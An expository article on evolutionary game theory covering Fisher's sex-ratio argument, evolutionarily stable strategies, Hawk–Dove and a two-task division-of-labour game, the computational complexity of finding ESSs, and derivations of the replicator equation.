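# Evolutionarily stable strategies, replicator dynamics and the division of labour

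## Games played in populations

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread or disappear in a population when the success of each depends on what everyone else does. It began in biology, with work on sex ratios and animal fights. Social scientists and philosophers have since taken it up, partly because the "evolution" can just as well be a change in customs or beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out.

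An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. Replicator dynamics is the standard equation for how the shares of strategies change as strategies with higher payoffs spread. When agents have several tasks to do, these ideas help explain why agents that start out alike end up in different jobs, and why the share of agents in each job can hold steady with nobody in charge.

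### The sex ratio

Most male northern elephant seals never mate, yet the species produces roughly as many males as females. The unmated males seem to contribute nothing to the herd. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher gave the now standard explanation in 1930, by comparing how many grandchildren parents can expect through sons and through daughters.

Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have, in total, as many children as the females. Suppose that 40 males and 60 females reach breeding age and have 240 children. The average male then has six children and the average female four, even if a handful of males father nearly all of them. A parent of four sons can therefore expect 24 grandchildren, and a parent of four daughters only 16. If the tendency to bear sons is heritable, it will spread and males will become more common, until the numbers are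 equal and sons no longer bring an advantage. If males outnumber females, the same process favours daughters. Hamilton (1967) set out this argument and added that it holds under polygamy and when the sexes have different death rates, provided those death rates are unrelated to the genes that influence the sex ratio.

Fisher's own version concerned the resources parents put into their young. Sober's *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern* puts it in algebra. If each son takes *c*ₘ in resources to raise and each daughter takes *c*_f, the population settles where *m* sons take the same total as *f* daughters, so that *mc*ₘ = *fc*_f. If a daughter takes twice as much to raise as a son, parents will raise two sons for every daughter.

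The idea predates Fisher. Osborne (1996), in *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio*, found its core in the first edition of Darwin's *Descent of Man* (1871), though Darwin dropped it from the second. Carl Düsing of Jena formulated it mathematically in 1883 and 1884. Edwards (2000), in *Carl Dusing (1884) on The Regulation of the Sex-Ratio*, treats Düsing's argument as the same as Darwin's, while Sober thinks Darwin's argument, unlike Düsing's, required monogamy. The arithmetic supports Sober here, because 240 children divided among 40 males average six each, however unequally the matings are distributed.

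Bearing sons is an advantage only when sons are scarce. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Once there are as many sons as daughters, a parent does equally well with any mix of the two. The argument therefore determines the proportion of each sex in the population, but not which parents bear which sex.

### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

Hamilton noticed that a parent able to choose would do best by producing only the scarcer sex, and described this as a play by the individual against the population. In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that measures how well a strategy does in an encounter. For people, it is hard to measure money and injury on one scale. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, argued that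 this difficulty disappears for animals, at least in principle, because food, injury and lost time can all be measured by their effect on reproduction. In other settings, the payoff may be the number of imitators a strategy attracts or the reward a learning program receives.

The running example is a game with two tasks, A and B. Two agents meet, and each does one of the tasks. Each entry in the payoff matrix is the payoff to the agent whose choice labels the row.

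| | Other agent does A | Other agent does B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent does A** | 1 | 5 |
| **Agent does B** | 3 | 2 |

Two agents who both do A get 1 each, and two who both do B get 2 each. When one does A and the other does B, the one doing A gets 5 and the one doing B gets 3. The game is symmetric because both agents have the same options and each agent's payoff depends in the same way on its own choice and the other's, so one payoff table is enough for both.

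Comparing the payoffs within each column shows that each agent does best by doing what the other does not. Against an A-doer, B yields 3 and A yields 1. Against a B-doer, A yields 5 and B yields 2. This is called a complementary or anti-coordination game. The agents still disagree about who should do what, since each would rather be the one doing A.

The main concept for analysing such games is the Nash equilibrium, which Nash (1951) defined in *Non-Cooperative Games* as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The two-task game has two equilibria in pure strategies, where each agent simply picks a task. Both require the agents to behave differently, with the first doing A and the second B, or the reverse.

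There is also a third equilibrium, in which they behave alike. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy and leaves the choice to chance. Nash showed that in equilibrium a mixture can include only pure strategies that are best replies, so all those it includes must earn the same. Suppose the other agent does A with probability *x*. Then

- doing A earns 1·*x* + 5·(1 − *x*) = 5 − 4*x*,
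- doing B earns 3·*x* + 2·(1 − *x*) = 2 + *x*.

The two payoffs are equal, at 2.6, when *x* = 3/5. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, and that at least one equilibrium is unchanged by the game's symmetries. In the two-task game, the symmetric equilibrium is the mixture of three fifths A and two fifths B.

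The same game can be played in a large population whose members meet in random pairs. The population state lists the share of agents using each strategy, here *x* for A and 1 − *x* for B. An agent's chance of meeting an A-doer equals the share of A-doers, so the same two formulas apply with *x* read as a share. If 70 per cent do A, then A earns 2.2 and B earns 2.7, so B's share should grow. If only half do A, then A earns 3 and B earns 2.5, so A's share should grow. Each task has a higher payoff when fewer agents do it, as with sons and daughters.

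### From Nash's thesis to *The Logic of Animal Conflict*

Nash himself gave equilibrium a population interpretation, which he called "mass action", in his doctoral thesis of 1950. In this interpretation, the players need neither full knowledge of the game nor any talent for complex reasoning. They learn from experience which strategies work, and the equilibrium mixture describes average behaviour in the population they come from. According to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), Nash never published this interpretation elsewhere. Biologists reached a similar idea by a different route.

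Richard Lewontin's *Evolution and the theory of games* (1961) was the first explicit use of game theory in evolutionary biology. In Lewontin's game, a whole population played against nature, and the payoff was its probability of surviving one generation. He expected natural populations to show the maximin strategy, the one that gives the best chance of survival in the worst case. Maynard Smith later objected that this tacitly assumes selection between groups. A trait that helps a species survive can still vanish from it if individuals without the trait leave more offspring. In *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, Sigmund (2005) identifies a second problem, which is that a strategy's success in a game against nature does not depend on how many others use it. The work on sex ratios by Robert MacArthur in 1965 and Hamilton in 1967 solved both problems because it treated individuals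 in one population as the competitors.

A manuscript about antlers directly prompted the ESS. George Price, an American working outside the usual channels of biology, sent it to *Nature*, and John Maynard Smith of the University of Sussex refereed it. Sigmund dates the submission to 1970, but *Birth of the first ESS* (2011), whose author found the lost manuscript, puts it in August 1968. Maynard Smith liked the argument but thought the paper far too long for *Nature*. He then worked out a formal definition of evolutionary stability during three months in Chicago. When he came to cite Price, he discovered that Price had never published the work. In an interview for Web of Stories he recalled, with some doubt about his memory, having to go and bang on Price's door in London. Maynard Smith introduced the term in 1972, in a chapter called "Game Theory and the Evolution of Fighting". His 1973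 paper with Price made it widely known.

Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked why animals of the same species seldom fight to kill. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer crash antlers but hold back when a rival turns and exposes its flank. The accepted explanation was that serious injuries would threaten the survival of the species, but this again relies on selection between groups. Maynard Smith and Price considered whether restraint could benefit the individual.

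They programmed five strategies into a computer. Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and flees from them. Hawk always uses them. Bully attacks, but gives way to an opponent who keeps fighting back. Retaliator fights conventionally unless attacked, and then hits back. Prober-Retaliator does the same but occasionally tries an attack to see whether the opponent will stand for it. The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. A win counted 60 points, a serious injury cost 100, a scratch cost 2, and an uninjured contestant could earn up to 20 for time and energy saved. These are some of the average payoffs:

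| Strategy | Against Mouse | Against Hawk | Against Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| Bully | 80.0 | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 56.7 | −20.1 | 26.9 |

Each column shows how a newcomer would fare in a population made up almost entirely of one type. Hawks thrive among Mice, but a population of Hawks would not last either, because Mice run away unhurt while Hawks injure each other, so Mice do best there. No type does better than Retaliator in a population of Retaliators, and Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator was an ESS. This slightly overstates the result, because Mouse ties with Retaliator at 29.0, so selection does not keep Mice out. By the paper's own calculation, Prober-Retaliator becomes the main type once Mice exceed 7 per cent. Such ties are why the formal definition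 of an ESS needs a second condition.

The result also depends on the parameter values. If the chance that a single dangerous move causes serious injury rose from 0.10 to 0.90, Hawk would be stable, because the first to strike would nearly always win. The limited-war strategies keep their advantage under moderate changes, however, and explaining it does not require any appeal to the good of the species.

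### Two readings of a mixture

The second half of the 1973 paper deals with contests in which nobody can be hurt and the prize, worth *v*, goes to whoever persists longer. Both sides lose more the longer the contest lasts. No fixed length of persistence is stable. If everyone gives up at the same moment, a mutant who holds out slightly longer wins every time, and if the usual contest is so long that each side loses more than half the value of the prize, a mutant who leaves at once does better than average. The stable outcome is a spread of persistence times with density (1/*v*)·e^(−*m*/*v*), where *m* is the loss a contestant accepts before giving up, so there are many short efforts and a few very long ones.

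Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that a population could produce this spread in two ways. Each individual might vary its persistence at random from contest to contest, or each might inherit a fixed persistence time, with the different times occurring in the right proportions across the population. Similarly, in the two-task game, every agent might do A with probability 3/5 at each meeting, or three fifths of the agents might always do A and the rest always do B. A randomly chosen partner does A with probability 3/5 in both populations, so the expected payoffs are identical. An observer could tell the two populations apart only by following the same agent through several meetings.

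The term evolutionarily stable strategy applies to the first reading, in which every individual plays the same randomised strategy. The corresponding term for a population of different types is evolutionarily stable state. With only two pure strategies the distinction matters little for stability, but with three or more a mixture can be stable in one sense but not the other. The distinction matters for the division of labour even with two strategies, because individuals who randomise have no fixed task, while individuals of different types each keep one task for life.

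### Role shares and role assignments

In a division of labour, agents whose results depend on one another do different tasks. The term can describe a whole population, in which some members do task A and others do task B, or the agents who meet. A population may divide its labour even though, in many of the pairs that meet, both agents do the same task.

The role share is the proportion of agents doing a task, whoever they are. In the two-task game the share of A-doers is stable at three fifths, because A yields a lower payoff than B above that point and a higher one below it. But if agents meet at random at this share, 36 per cent of pairs consist of two A-doers and 16 per cent of two B-doers. Only 48 per cent split the tasks, although both agents in each of the other pairs would have gained from doing so. The average payoff is therefore 2.6, compared with 4 for agents in pairs that split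 the tasks.

A role assignment is a rule or pattern that fixes which agents do which task. Suppose that whoever arrives first does A and whoever arrives second does B. Every pair now splits the tasks, so half the agents do A instead of three fifths. Nobody gains by breaking the rule alone, because the first arrival's payoff would fall from 5 to 2 and the second's from 3 to 1.

The share of agents on each task can be stable even when individual assignments are not. A colony could keep 60 per cent of its members on task A for years while every member moved back and forth between the tasks, as long as equal numbers moved each way each day. Counting the agents on each task would not reveal this movement. A rule that produces stable assignments may also have no other merit. Maynard Smith showed in 1974 that a label such as early or late arrival can settle a contest even when it has no bearing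 on who would win a longer one. A rule that gives the prize to the late arrival is as stable as one that gives it to the early arrival, and whichever is established first will persist.

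## What makes a strategy evolutionarily stable

### Deriving the two conditions

Suppose that nearly everyone in a large population uses strategy *x*, the resident strategy, and that a small share ε of mutants uses a different strategy *y*. Either strategy may be mixed. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for the expected payoff to an agent using *x* against an agent using *y*. Agents meet at random, so each one meets a mutant with probability ε and a resident with probability 1 − ε. On average,

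- residents earn (1 − ε)·*u*(*x*, *x*) + ε·*u*(*x*, *y*),
- mutants earn (1 − ε)·*u*(*y*, *x*) + ε·*u*(*y*, *y*).

The strategy *x* is an ESS if, for every *y* other than *x*, residents earn more than mutants whenever ε is small enough. The difference between the two payoffs is

(1 − ε)·[*u*(*x*, *x*) − *u*(*y*, *x*)] + ε·[*u*(*x*, *y*) − *u*(*y*, *y*)].

While mutants are rare, encounters with residents decide the sign of this expression. Encounters with mutants matter only if residents and mutants do exactly equally well against residents. This yields two conditions:

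1. **Equilibrium condition.** *u*(*x*, *x*) ≥ *u*(*y*, *x*) for every *y*.
2. **Stability condition.** If *u*(*x*, *x*) = *u*(*y*, *x*) for some *y* other than *x*, then *u*(*x*, *y*) > *u*(*y*, *y*).

The equilibrium condition rules out populations in which a lone mutant would do better than everyone else. In the two-task game, it excludes a population that does only A, because a single individual doing B would earn 3 while the others earn 1. The stability condition applies to mutants that earn as much against residents as residents do. Selection does not act against such mutants while they are too rare to meet each other, so an ESS must earn more against them than they earn against each other.

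Retaliator fails the stability condition in the 1973 contests, because it earns the same as Mouse not only against Retaliator but also against Mouse.

### Hawk–Dove and the two-task game

The standard example is Hawk–Dove, a simplified version of the 1973 contests. Two animals compete for a prize worth *V*. A Hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent backs down, and a Dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. When two Hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury that costs *C*, so each can expect (*V* − *C*)/2. Two Doves share the prize. With *V* = 2 and *C* = 6, the payoffs to the row player are:

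| | Against Hawk | Against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −2 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

Neither pure strategy is stable, because a Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn −2, and a Hawk among Doves earns 2 while the Doves earn 1. If residents play Hawk with probability *h*, Hawk earns 2 − 4*h* against them and Dove earns 1 − *h*. The two payoffs are equal, at 2/3, when *h* = 1/3. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the equilibrium probability of Hawk is *V*/*C* whenever *V* is less than *C*.

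Since Hawk and Dove earn the same against this mixture, so does every mixture of them. Every possible mutant therefore ties with the residents, and the stability condition has to exclude them all. Take a mutant that plays Hawk with probability *q*:

- A resident earns 4/3 − 2*q* against the mutant.
- The mutant earns 1 − 3*q*² against itself.
- The difference is 3(*q* − 1/3)².

The square is positive for every *q* except 1/3, so the mixture is an ESS. For example, a pure Hawk earns −2 against another Hawk, while a resident earns −2/3. A pure Dove earns 1 against another Dove, while a resident earns 4/3. A pair in which one animal plays Hawk and the other plays Dove is also a Nash equilibrium, but it is not an ESS because the animals would need a way to tell who plays which role.

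The two-task game works the same way. Against residents who do A with probability 3/5, both tasks earn 2.6. Against a mutant that does A with probability *q*, residents earn 3.8 − 2*q* and the mutant earns 2 + 4*q* − 5*q*². The difference is 5(*q* − 3/5)², which is positive unless *q* = 3/5, so doing A with probability 3/5 is an ESS.

Stefan Geritz's 2011 lecture notes, *Evolution and the theory of games* (also the title of Lewontin's paper), give a formula for all such games. Let the payoffs be *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second. If *a* < *c* and *d* < *b*, so that each strategy is the better reply to the other, the ESS plays the first strategy with probability (*b* − *d*)/(*b* − *d* + *c* − *a*). For the two-task game, this probability is 3/(3 + 2) = 3/5. If *a* > *c* or *d* > *b*, at least one pure strategy is an ESS. A game with two pure strategies therefore always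 has an ESS unless some of these payoffs are equal.

Geritz applies the formula to parents who can stay with their brood or leave. Raising the brood reduces fitness by *C*, which two staying parents share equally and a lone parent bears alone. Surviving offspring add *V*/2 to each parent's fitness, and the brood dies if both parents leave. When *V* exceeds 2*C*, the ESS is to stay with probability (*V* − 2*C*)/(*V* − *C*). With *V* = 10 and *C* = 2, parents stay three quarters of the time, and one brood in sixteen loses both parents, although either parent would have done better by staying once the other had left.

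The definition also covers interactions with a whole population instead of a single opponent. In Geritz's version of the sex-ratio argument, the resident mothers bear half sons and half daughters. A rare mutant that bears any other proportion of sons initially has as many grandchildren as the residents, but it makes the sex it overproduces slightly more common. It then has fewer grandchildren than the residents, by an amount roughly proportional to its share of the population and to the square of that proportion's deviation from one half.

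### Three definitions that agree

The ESS definition allows each kind of mutant its own threshold, below which residents earn more. Two other definitions look stronger or simply different:

- A strategy has a **uniform invasion barrier** if one threshold works against every mutant.
- A strategy *x* is **locally superior** if *u*(*x*, *z*) > *u*(*z*, *z*) for every other strategy *z* sufficiently close to *x*.

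The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Hofbauer and colleagues (1979) with the theorem that both are equivalent to being an ESS.

The link between them is a change of viewpoint. A population with a share ε of mutants behaves, on average, like the single strategy *z* = (1 − ε)*x* + ε*y*. Because expected payoffs are averages,

*u*(*x*, *z*) − *u*(*z*, *z*) = ε·[*u*(*x*, *z*) − *u*(*y*, *z*)].

The left side is positive when *x* does better against *z* than *z* does against itself. The right side is positive when residents earn more than mutants. Local superiority therefore means that residents earn more than mutants in every mixed population whose average is close enough to *x*. The distance from *x* to any mutant strategy is bounded, so a single small ε keeps the average close enough for all mutants and is therefore a uniform barrier. Conversely, every *z* near *x* is the average of a population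 with a small share of some mutant, so a uniform barrier implies local superiority.

We still need to show that an ESS has a single positive threshold that works for all mutants, since the thresholds for infinitely many mutants might shrink towards zero. We need only consider mutants that leave out at least one pure strategy used by *x*, because any other mutant is a mixture of *x* with one of these and its threshold is at least as high. The mutants that leave out such a strategy form a closed and bounded set. Their thresholds are all positive and vary continuously across the set, so they have a positive minimum.

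The barrier can be low enough that a moderately large group of mutants overcomes it. Suppose that two agents earn 1 each if both go left, 2 each if both go right, and nothing if they differ. If a share ε of the population goes right and the rest go left, right-goers earn 2ε on average and left-goers earn 1 − ε. Going left is therefore an ESS, but it resists mutants only when they make up less than a third of the population. If a larger group switched together, going right would spread, and everyone would eventually earn 2 instead of 1. In Hawk–Dove, by contrast, residents who play the one-third mixture earn more than a single type of mutant at any share.

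### Between Nash and strict Nash equilibrium

A strict Nash equilibrium is one in which any player who changes strategy alone does worse. If *x* played against itself is a strict equilibrium, then *x* is an ESS, because the stability condition applies only to mutants that tie with *x*, and none do. An ESS need not be strict, however. The Hawk–Dove mixture is an ESS, but no mixed equilibrium is strict, because the pure strategies it mixes all earn the same payoff against it.

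A pure ESS can also fail to be strict. Ghatak, Rao and Shaiju (2012), in *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations*, give a game in which both agents lose 1 if they both choose the first strategy and otherwise get 0. If residents choose the second strategy, mutants get 0 against them, just as residents do. But mutants who choose the first strategy with probability *q* > 0 lose *q*² on average against each other, while residents lose nothing against mutants, so the second strategy is an ESS.

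The equilibrium condition makes every ESS a Nash equilibrium when played against itself, but some Nash equilibria are not ESSs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, two agents earn 2 each if both choose *S*₁ and 1 each otherwise. Everyone choosing *S*₂ is a Nash equilibrium, since nobody can gain by switching alone. But a lone mutant who chooses *S*₁ loses nothing, and once a second one appears, the two can earn 2 each when they meet, so the mutants spread.

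### How many ESSs a game can have

If an ESS *x* uses every pure strategy, it is the game's only ESS. All the pure strategies earn the same against *x*, so every other strategy *y* earns as much against *x* as *x* itself does. The stability condition then requires *u*(*x*, *y*) > *u*(*y*, *y*) for every such *y*. No other strategy is therefore a best reply to itself, so the game has no other symmetric Nash equilibrium. In the two-task game, the 0.6 mixture is thus the only ESS.

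Etessami and Lochbihler, in *The Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, prove more generally that if *x* is an ESS, no other symmetric equilibrium can consist solely of pure strategies that are best replies to *x*. In particular, two ESSs cannot use the same set of pure strategies. A game with *n* pure strategies has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of them, so it has finitely many ESSs.

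These results depend on agents meeting in pairs. *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Multiplayer Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) gives a game for groups of three with two pure strategies. The first strategy earns more than the second only when its share of the population is between one third and one half. A share of one half is stable because the first strategy earns more than the second just below that share and less above it. A share of zero is also stable because a rare user of the first strategy earns less than users of the second. The game therefore has one ESS that uses both strategies and another that uses only the second. When agents meet in pairs, payoffs change linearly with the shares, so which of the two strategies earns more can change only once as the shares vary.

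### Games without an ESS

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but not every game has an ESS. In rock-paper-scissors, a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The only equilibrium is to play each option with probability 1/3. Every mutant earns 0 against this mixture and against itself, and the mixture earns 0 against every mutant. To be stable, the mixture would have to earn strictly more against each mutant than the mutant earns against itself, so the game has no ESS.

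This might look like an accident of the zeros. Etessami and Lochbihler show that it is not by giving ties a payoff of *a*. The equal mixture then earns *a*/3 against any mutant. A mutant that plays the three options with probabilities *p*, *q* and *r* earns *a*(*p*² + *q*² + *r*²) against itself, because its wins and losses cancel out. The sum of squares is greater than 1/3 for every mixture except the equal one. The results are:

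| Payoff for a tie | ESSs |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | One, the equal mixture |
| From 0 to 1 | None |
| Above 1 | Three, one for each pure option |

When ties hurt, agents gain by differing from each other and the mixture is stable, as in the two-task game. When ties pay better than winning, agents gain by copying each other. A range of payoffs between these cases has no ESS. We cannot predict what a population would do in that range from the definition alone, because we also need an account of how shares change over time.

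### Ties, drift and weaker definitions

Sometimes a population lacks an ESS for a less troubling reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a game with four strategies in which *S*₁ and *S*₂ always earn 1, while *S*₃ and *S*₄ always earn 1/2. Neither *S*₁ nor *S*₂ is an ESS, because the two tie in every encounter. Their shares can drift, meaning they change by chance rather than through differences in payoff, but any mixture of the two drives out *S*₃ and *S*₄.

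One solution is to weaken the stability condition from "greater than" to "at least". A strategy that meets this weaker condition is called neutrally stable. Mutants may match its payoff indefinitely, but they cannot exceed it while they are rare. Both *S*₁ and *S*₂ are neutrally stable, and so is the equal mixture in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

Neutral stability does not guarantee that mutants disappear, so mutants that persist can undermine the resident strategy. In the 1973 contests, Retaliator is neutrally stable, since only Mouse ties with it. But the share of Mice can rise by chance past 7 per cent, and Prober-Retaliator can then invade, even though it could not invade the original population.

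Thomas proposed a different solution in the 1980s, the evolutionarily stable set. Each strategy in the set must do at least as well against any nearby strategy as the nearby strategy does against itself, and strictly better if the nearby strategy lies outside the set. The set must also include its own boundary. All the mixtures of *S*₁ and *S*₂ form such a set. The mixtures of Retaliator with up to 7 per cent Mouse do not, because nothing stops a population at the edge from drifting out. Requiring a stable set rules out this danger, which neutral stability does not, but we can no longer predict a particular strategy or share.

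Neither revised definition guarantees that a solution exists. If a tie in rock-paper-scissors earns between 0 and 1, mutants do better against themselves than the equal mixture does against them. The mixture is therefore not even neutrally stable, and the game has no evolutionarily stable set. Swinkels (1992) proposed another version, the equilibrium evolutionarily stable set. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this growing list of definitions to the problem the ESS was supposed to help solve, which was how to choose among several Nash equilibria.

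### Mutants that arrive together

The definition covers one kind of mutant at a time. Ghatak and colleagues give an example in which two kinds arrive together. Two agents each lose 1 if they choose the same option and get 0 if they differ. The ESS is to choose each option half the time. Suppose that some mutants choose the first option a quarter of the time and an equal number choose it three quarters of the time. The population still splits evenly between the options and everyone loses 1/2 on average, so selection does not remove either group.

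The two-task game has the same weakness. If some mutants always do A and others always do B, in a ratio of three to two, the share of A-doers stays at 60 per cent and everyone earns 2.6. If the ratio is different, one task becomes too common, and mutants who always do the other task earn more than the residents. The stable share of A-doers is still 60 per cent, but mutants who always do one task can replace the residents who randomise.

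Ghatak and colleagues also examine a stricter definition, under which a strategy must have a higher payoff than every mutant when several kinds arrive at once. They prove that a strategy that can withstand any two kinds of mutant at once can withstand any number, and that such a strategy must be pure. If all the pure strategies in a mixture arrive as separate mutants, the mixture's payoff is an average of theirs, so it cannot exceed the highest. Under this definition, the two-task game therefore has no stable strategy, which makes the definition a poor tool for studying how populations divide their labour.

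### Finding an ESS by computer

To check whether a strategy is a Nash equilibrium against itself, one only needs to compare it with each pure strategy, because a mixture can never earn more than its best component. This shortcut fails for the stability condition when there are three or more pure strategies. Ganzfried (2018), in *Optimization-Based Algorithm for Evolutionarily Stable Strategies against Pure Mutations*, gives this example:

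| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Strategy 2** | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Strategy 3** | 2 | 4 | 0 |

All three strategies earn 2 against strategy 1. In a population that plays strategy 1, mutants who play only strategy 2 cannot invade, because they earn 0 against each other while the residents earn 1 against them. The same is true of strategy 3. But strategies 2 and 3 are complementary, so a mutant that plays each with equal probability can invade: it earns 2 against itself, while the residents earn 1 against it.

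Etessami and Lochbihler used this kind of hidden combination to prove that finding an ESS is hard. Their construction turns any network into a game whose strategies are the network's nodes plus one more, *a*, which is the only candidate for an ESS. Each node earns as much against *a* as *a* earns against itself, and it earns 1 against nodes it is linked to and 0 against other nodes. If *k* nodes are all linked to each other, a mutant that plays them with equal probability earns (*k* − 1)/*k* against itself. This equals what *a* earns against the mutant, so *a* fails the stability condition. If no such group exists, *a* is an ESS. Deciding whether this game has an ESS is therefore as hard as proving that a network has no group of *k* mutually linked nodes, and no known method for doing that stays fast as networks grow.

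Computer scientists classify such problems by how easily one can check an answer. In the class NP, every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP, every "no" does. Etessami and Lochbihler proved that deciding whether an ESS exists is at least as hard as every problem in either class. Conitzer (2018) proved in *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* that the problem is among the hardest in a class called Σ₂ᵖ. A typical problem in this class is to decide whether some choice works no matter what choice follows it. Deciding whether an ESS exists has this form, because an ESS must repel every mutant.

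Conitzer finds it ironic that an ESS, which is meant to describe the outcome of a simple natural process, is harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium. But the result concerns the worst case, and Conitzer adds that games met in practice may have structure that makes them easier. Part of the difficulty comes from pure strategies that tie with an ESS but aren't used in it. Etessami and Lochbihler showed that looking only for a regular ESS, one that uses every pure strategy that ties with it, makes the problem NP-complete, which is probably easier.

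Avramopoulos (2015), in *On the computational complexity of evolution*, proved that checking whether a given strategy is an ESS is coNP-complete even in common-payoff games, where the agents share a common interest. Melissourgos and Spirakis (2017), in *Existence of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies Remains Hard to Decide*, showed that deciding whether a game has an ESS stays coNP-hard when payoffs vary within certain ranges, but they also point out that large games with independent random payoffs almost surely have one. For games with more than two players, Blanc and Hansen (2022), in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, showed that checking a given strategy is as hard as deciding whether a condition on polynomials holds for all real numbers.

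Finding ESSs is feasible in small games. Ganzfried's 2025 program for multiplayer games goes through every set of pure strategies, looks for symmetric equilibria that use exactly that set, and searches for a mutant that could invade each equilibrium. On a laptop, it solved 600 random three-player games with three to eight pure strategies. Games with eight strategies took 15 seconds on average, and 580 of the 600 games had at least one ESS. The program works to a fixed numerical precision and ignores mutants very close to the resident strategy, so its answers are not exact proofs.

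*Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) extends the approach to two-player games in which players act on private information. In one example, two lines of cancer cells each receive an unreliable signal about the strength of a treatment, and then either multiply, become resistant or go dormant. The game has seven symmetric equilibria, but only three are ESSs, and in all three the cells respond to each signal in a single fixed way. The four equilibria with mixed responses fail because a mutant with a fixed response does as well as the mixture against the mixture, and better than the mixture against other mutants. Among random games with private information, 20 out of 25 had an ESS in the smallest version and 11 out of 25 in the largest. In the largest version, the program found an average of 11.6 symmetric equilibria per game but fewer than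 one ESS.

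## Replicator dynamics and three ways to derive it

The definition of an ESS compares the payoffs of residents and mutants, but it contains no rule for how quickly a strategy gains or loses ground. The replicator equation supplies one. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of the population using strategy *i*, *f*ᵢ the payoff to that strategy in the current population state, and *φ* the average payoff across the whole population, *x*₁*f*₁ + *x*₂*f*₂ + … . Then

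d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *φ*).

The left side is the rate at which the strategy's share changes. The share of a strategy that earns 0.1 more than the average grows at a rate of 10 per cent per unit of time, and the share of one that earns less than the average shrinks. The equation first appeared in a model of reproduction, but it also follows from models of copying and of individual learning.

### From exponential growth

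Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, considered individuals that use one pure strategy all their lives and have offspring that use the same one. They took the payoff to be a growth rate, meaning births minus deaths per individual per unit of time. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. If *n*ᵢ individuals use strategy *i*, their number grows at rate *f*ᵢ, so d*n*ᵢ/d*t* = *f*ᵢ*n*ᵢ.
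2. Adding up all the strategies, the total population *N* grows at the average rate, so d*N*/d*t* = *φN*.
3. The share is *x*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ/*N*. The growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of the top minus that of the bottom, so *x*ᵢ grows at rate *f*ᵢ − *φ*.

The total may rise or fall while this happens. Adding the same amount to every payoff does not affect the shares, because the average rises by that amount too.

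The derivation treats numbers of individuals as continuous quantities and ignores chance, which is reasonable only in a large population. It also assumes that births and deaths happen continuously. If generations are separate and each user of strategy *i* leaves 1 + *f*ᵢ individuals in the next one, the strategy's share changes by *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *φ*)/(1 + *φ*) each generation.

Suppose that 500 agents do A and 500 do B in the two-task game, and that each unit of payoff adds 1 per cent to growth per generation. Each A-doer then earns 3 and each B-doer earns 2.5, so the next generation has on average 515 A-doers and 512.5 B-doers, and A's share rises from 50 to 50.12 per cent. The continuous equation gives almost the same rise, 0.125 percentage points instead of 0.122. With much larger payoffs per generation, the population can jump past a state it would otherwise approach smoothly, which can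 change whether that state is stable.

### From imitation

Strategies can also spread because agents copy them. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996) asked how an agent should copy others if it sees what one other agent did and earned after each round and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower the expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the probabilities of each option's payoffs. Among the rules that bring the largest expected improvement, there is only one under which an agent never copies another who earned less. Under this rule, the probability of copying an agent who earned more is proportional to the difference in payoffs. If all payoffs lie between a minimum *α* and a maximum *ω*, the best factor of proportionality is 1/(*ω* − *α*), the largest that keeps every probability at or below one.

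The replicator equation follows from counting who switches. Suppose an agent who observes a higher-earning strategy switches to it with probability *σ* times the payoff difference. If agents observe each other at random, a user of *j* observes a user of *i* with probability *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and the reverse is equally likely. When *i* earns more, a share *σx*ᵢ*x*ⱼ(*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ) of the population moves from *j* to *i* and nobody moves back. When *i* earns less, the same expression is negative and gives the share that *i* loses to *j*. Summing over all *j* gives *σx*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *φ*), which is the replicator equation with *σ* setting the speed.

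This calculation uses average payoffs, but real agents see only what someone earned in one round. Proportional imitation still works because, for any two realised payoffs, the chance of switching one way minus the chance of switching the other way equals *σ* times the gap between them. Random variation in payoffs therefore cancels out on average.

It doesn't cancel under the simpler rule of copying anyone who did better. For a version of Schlag's counterexample, suppose one option always yields 2 and another yields 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The second averages 4, but its users do worse than users of the safe option six times in ten. They therefore switch to the safe option more often than its users switch to theirs, and a large population ends up on the safe option despite its lower average.

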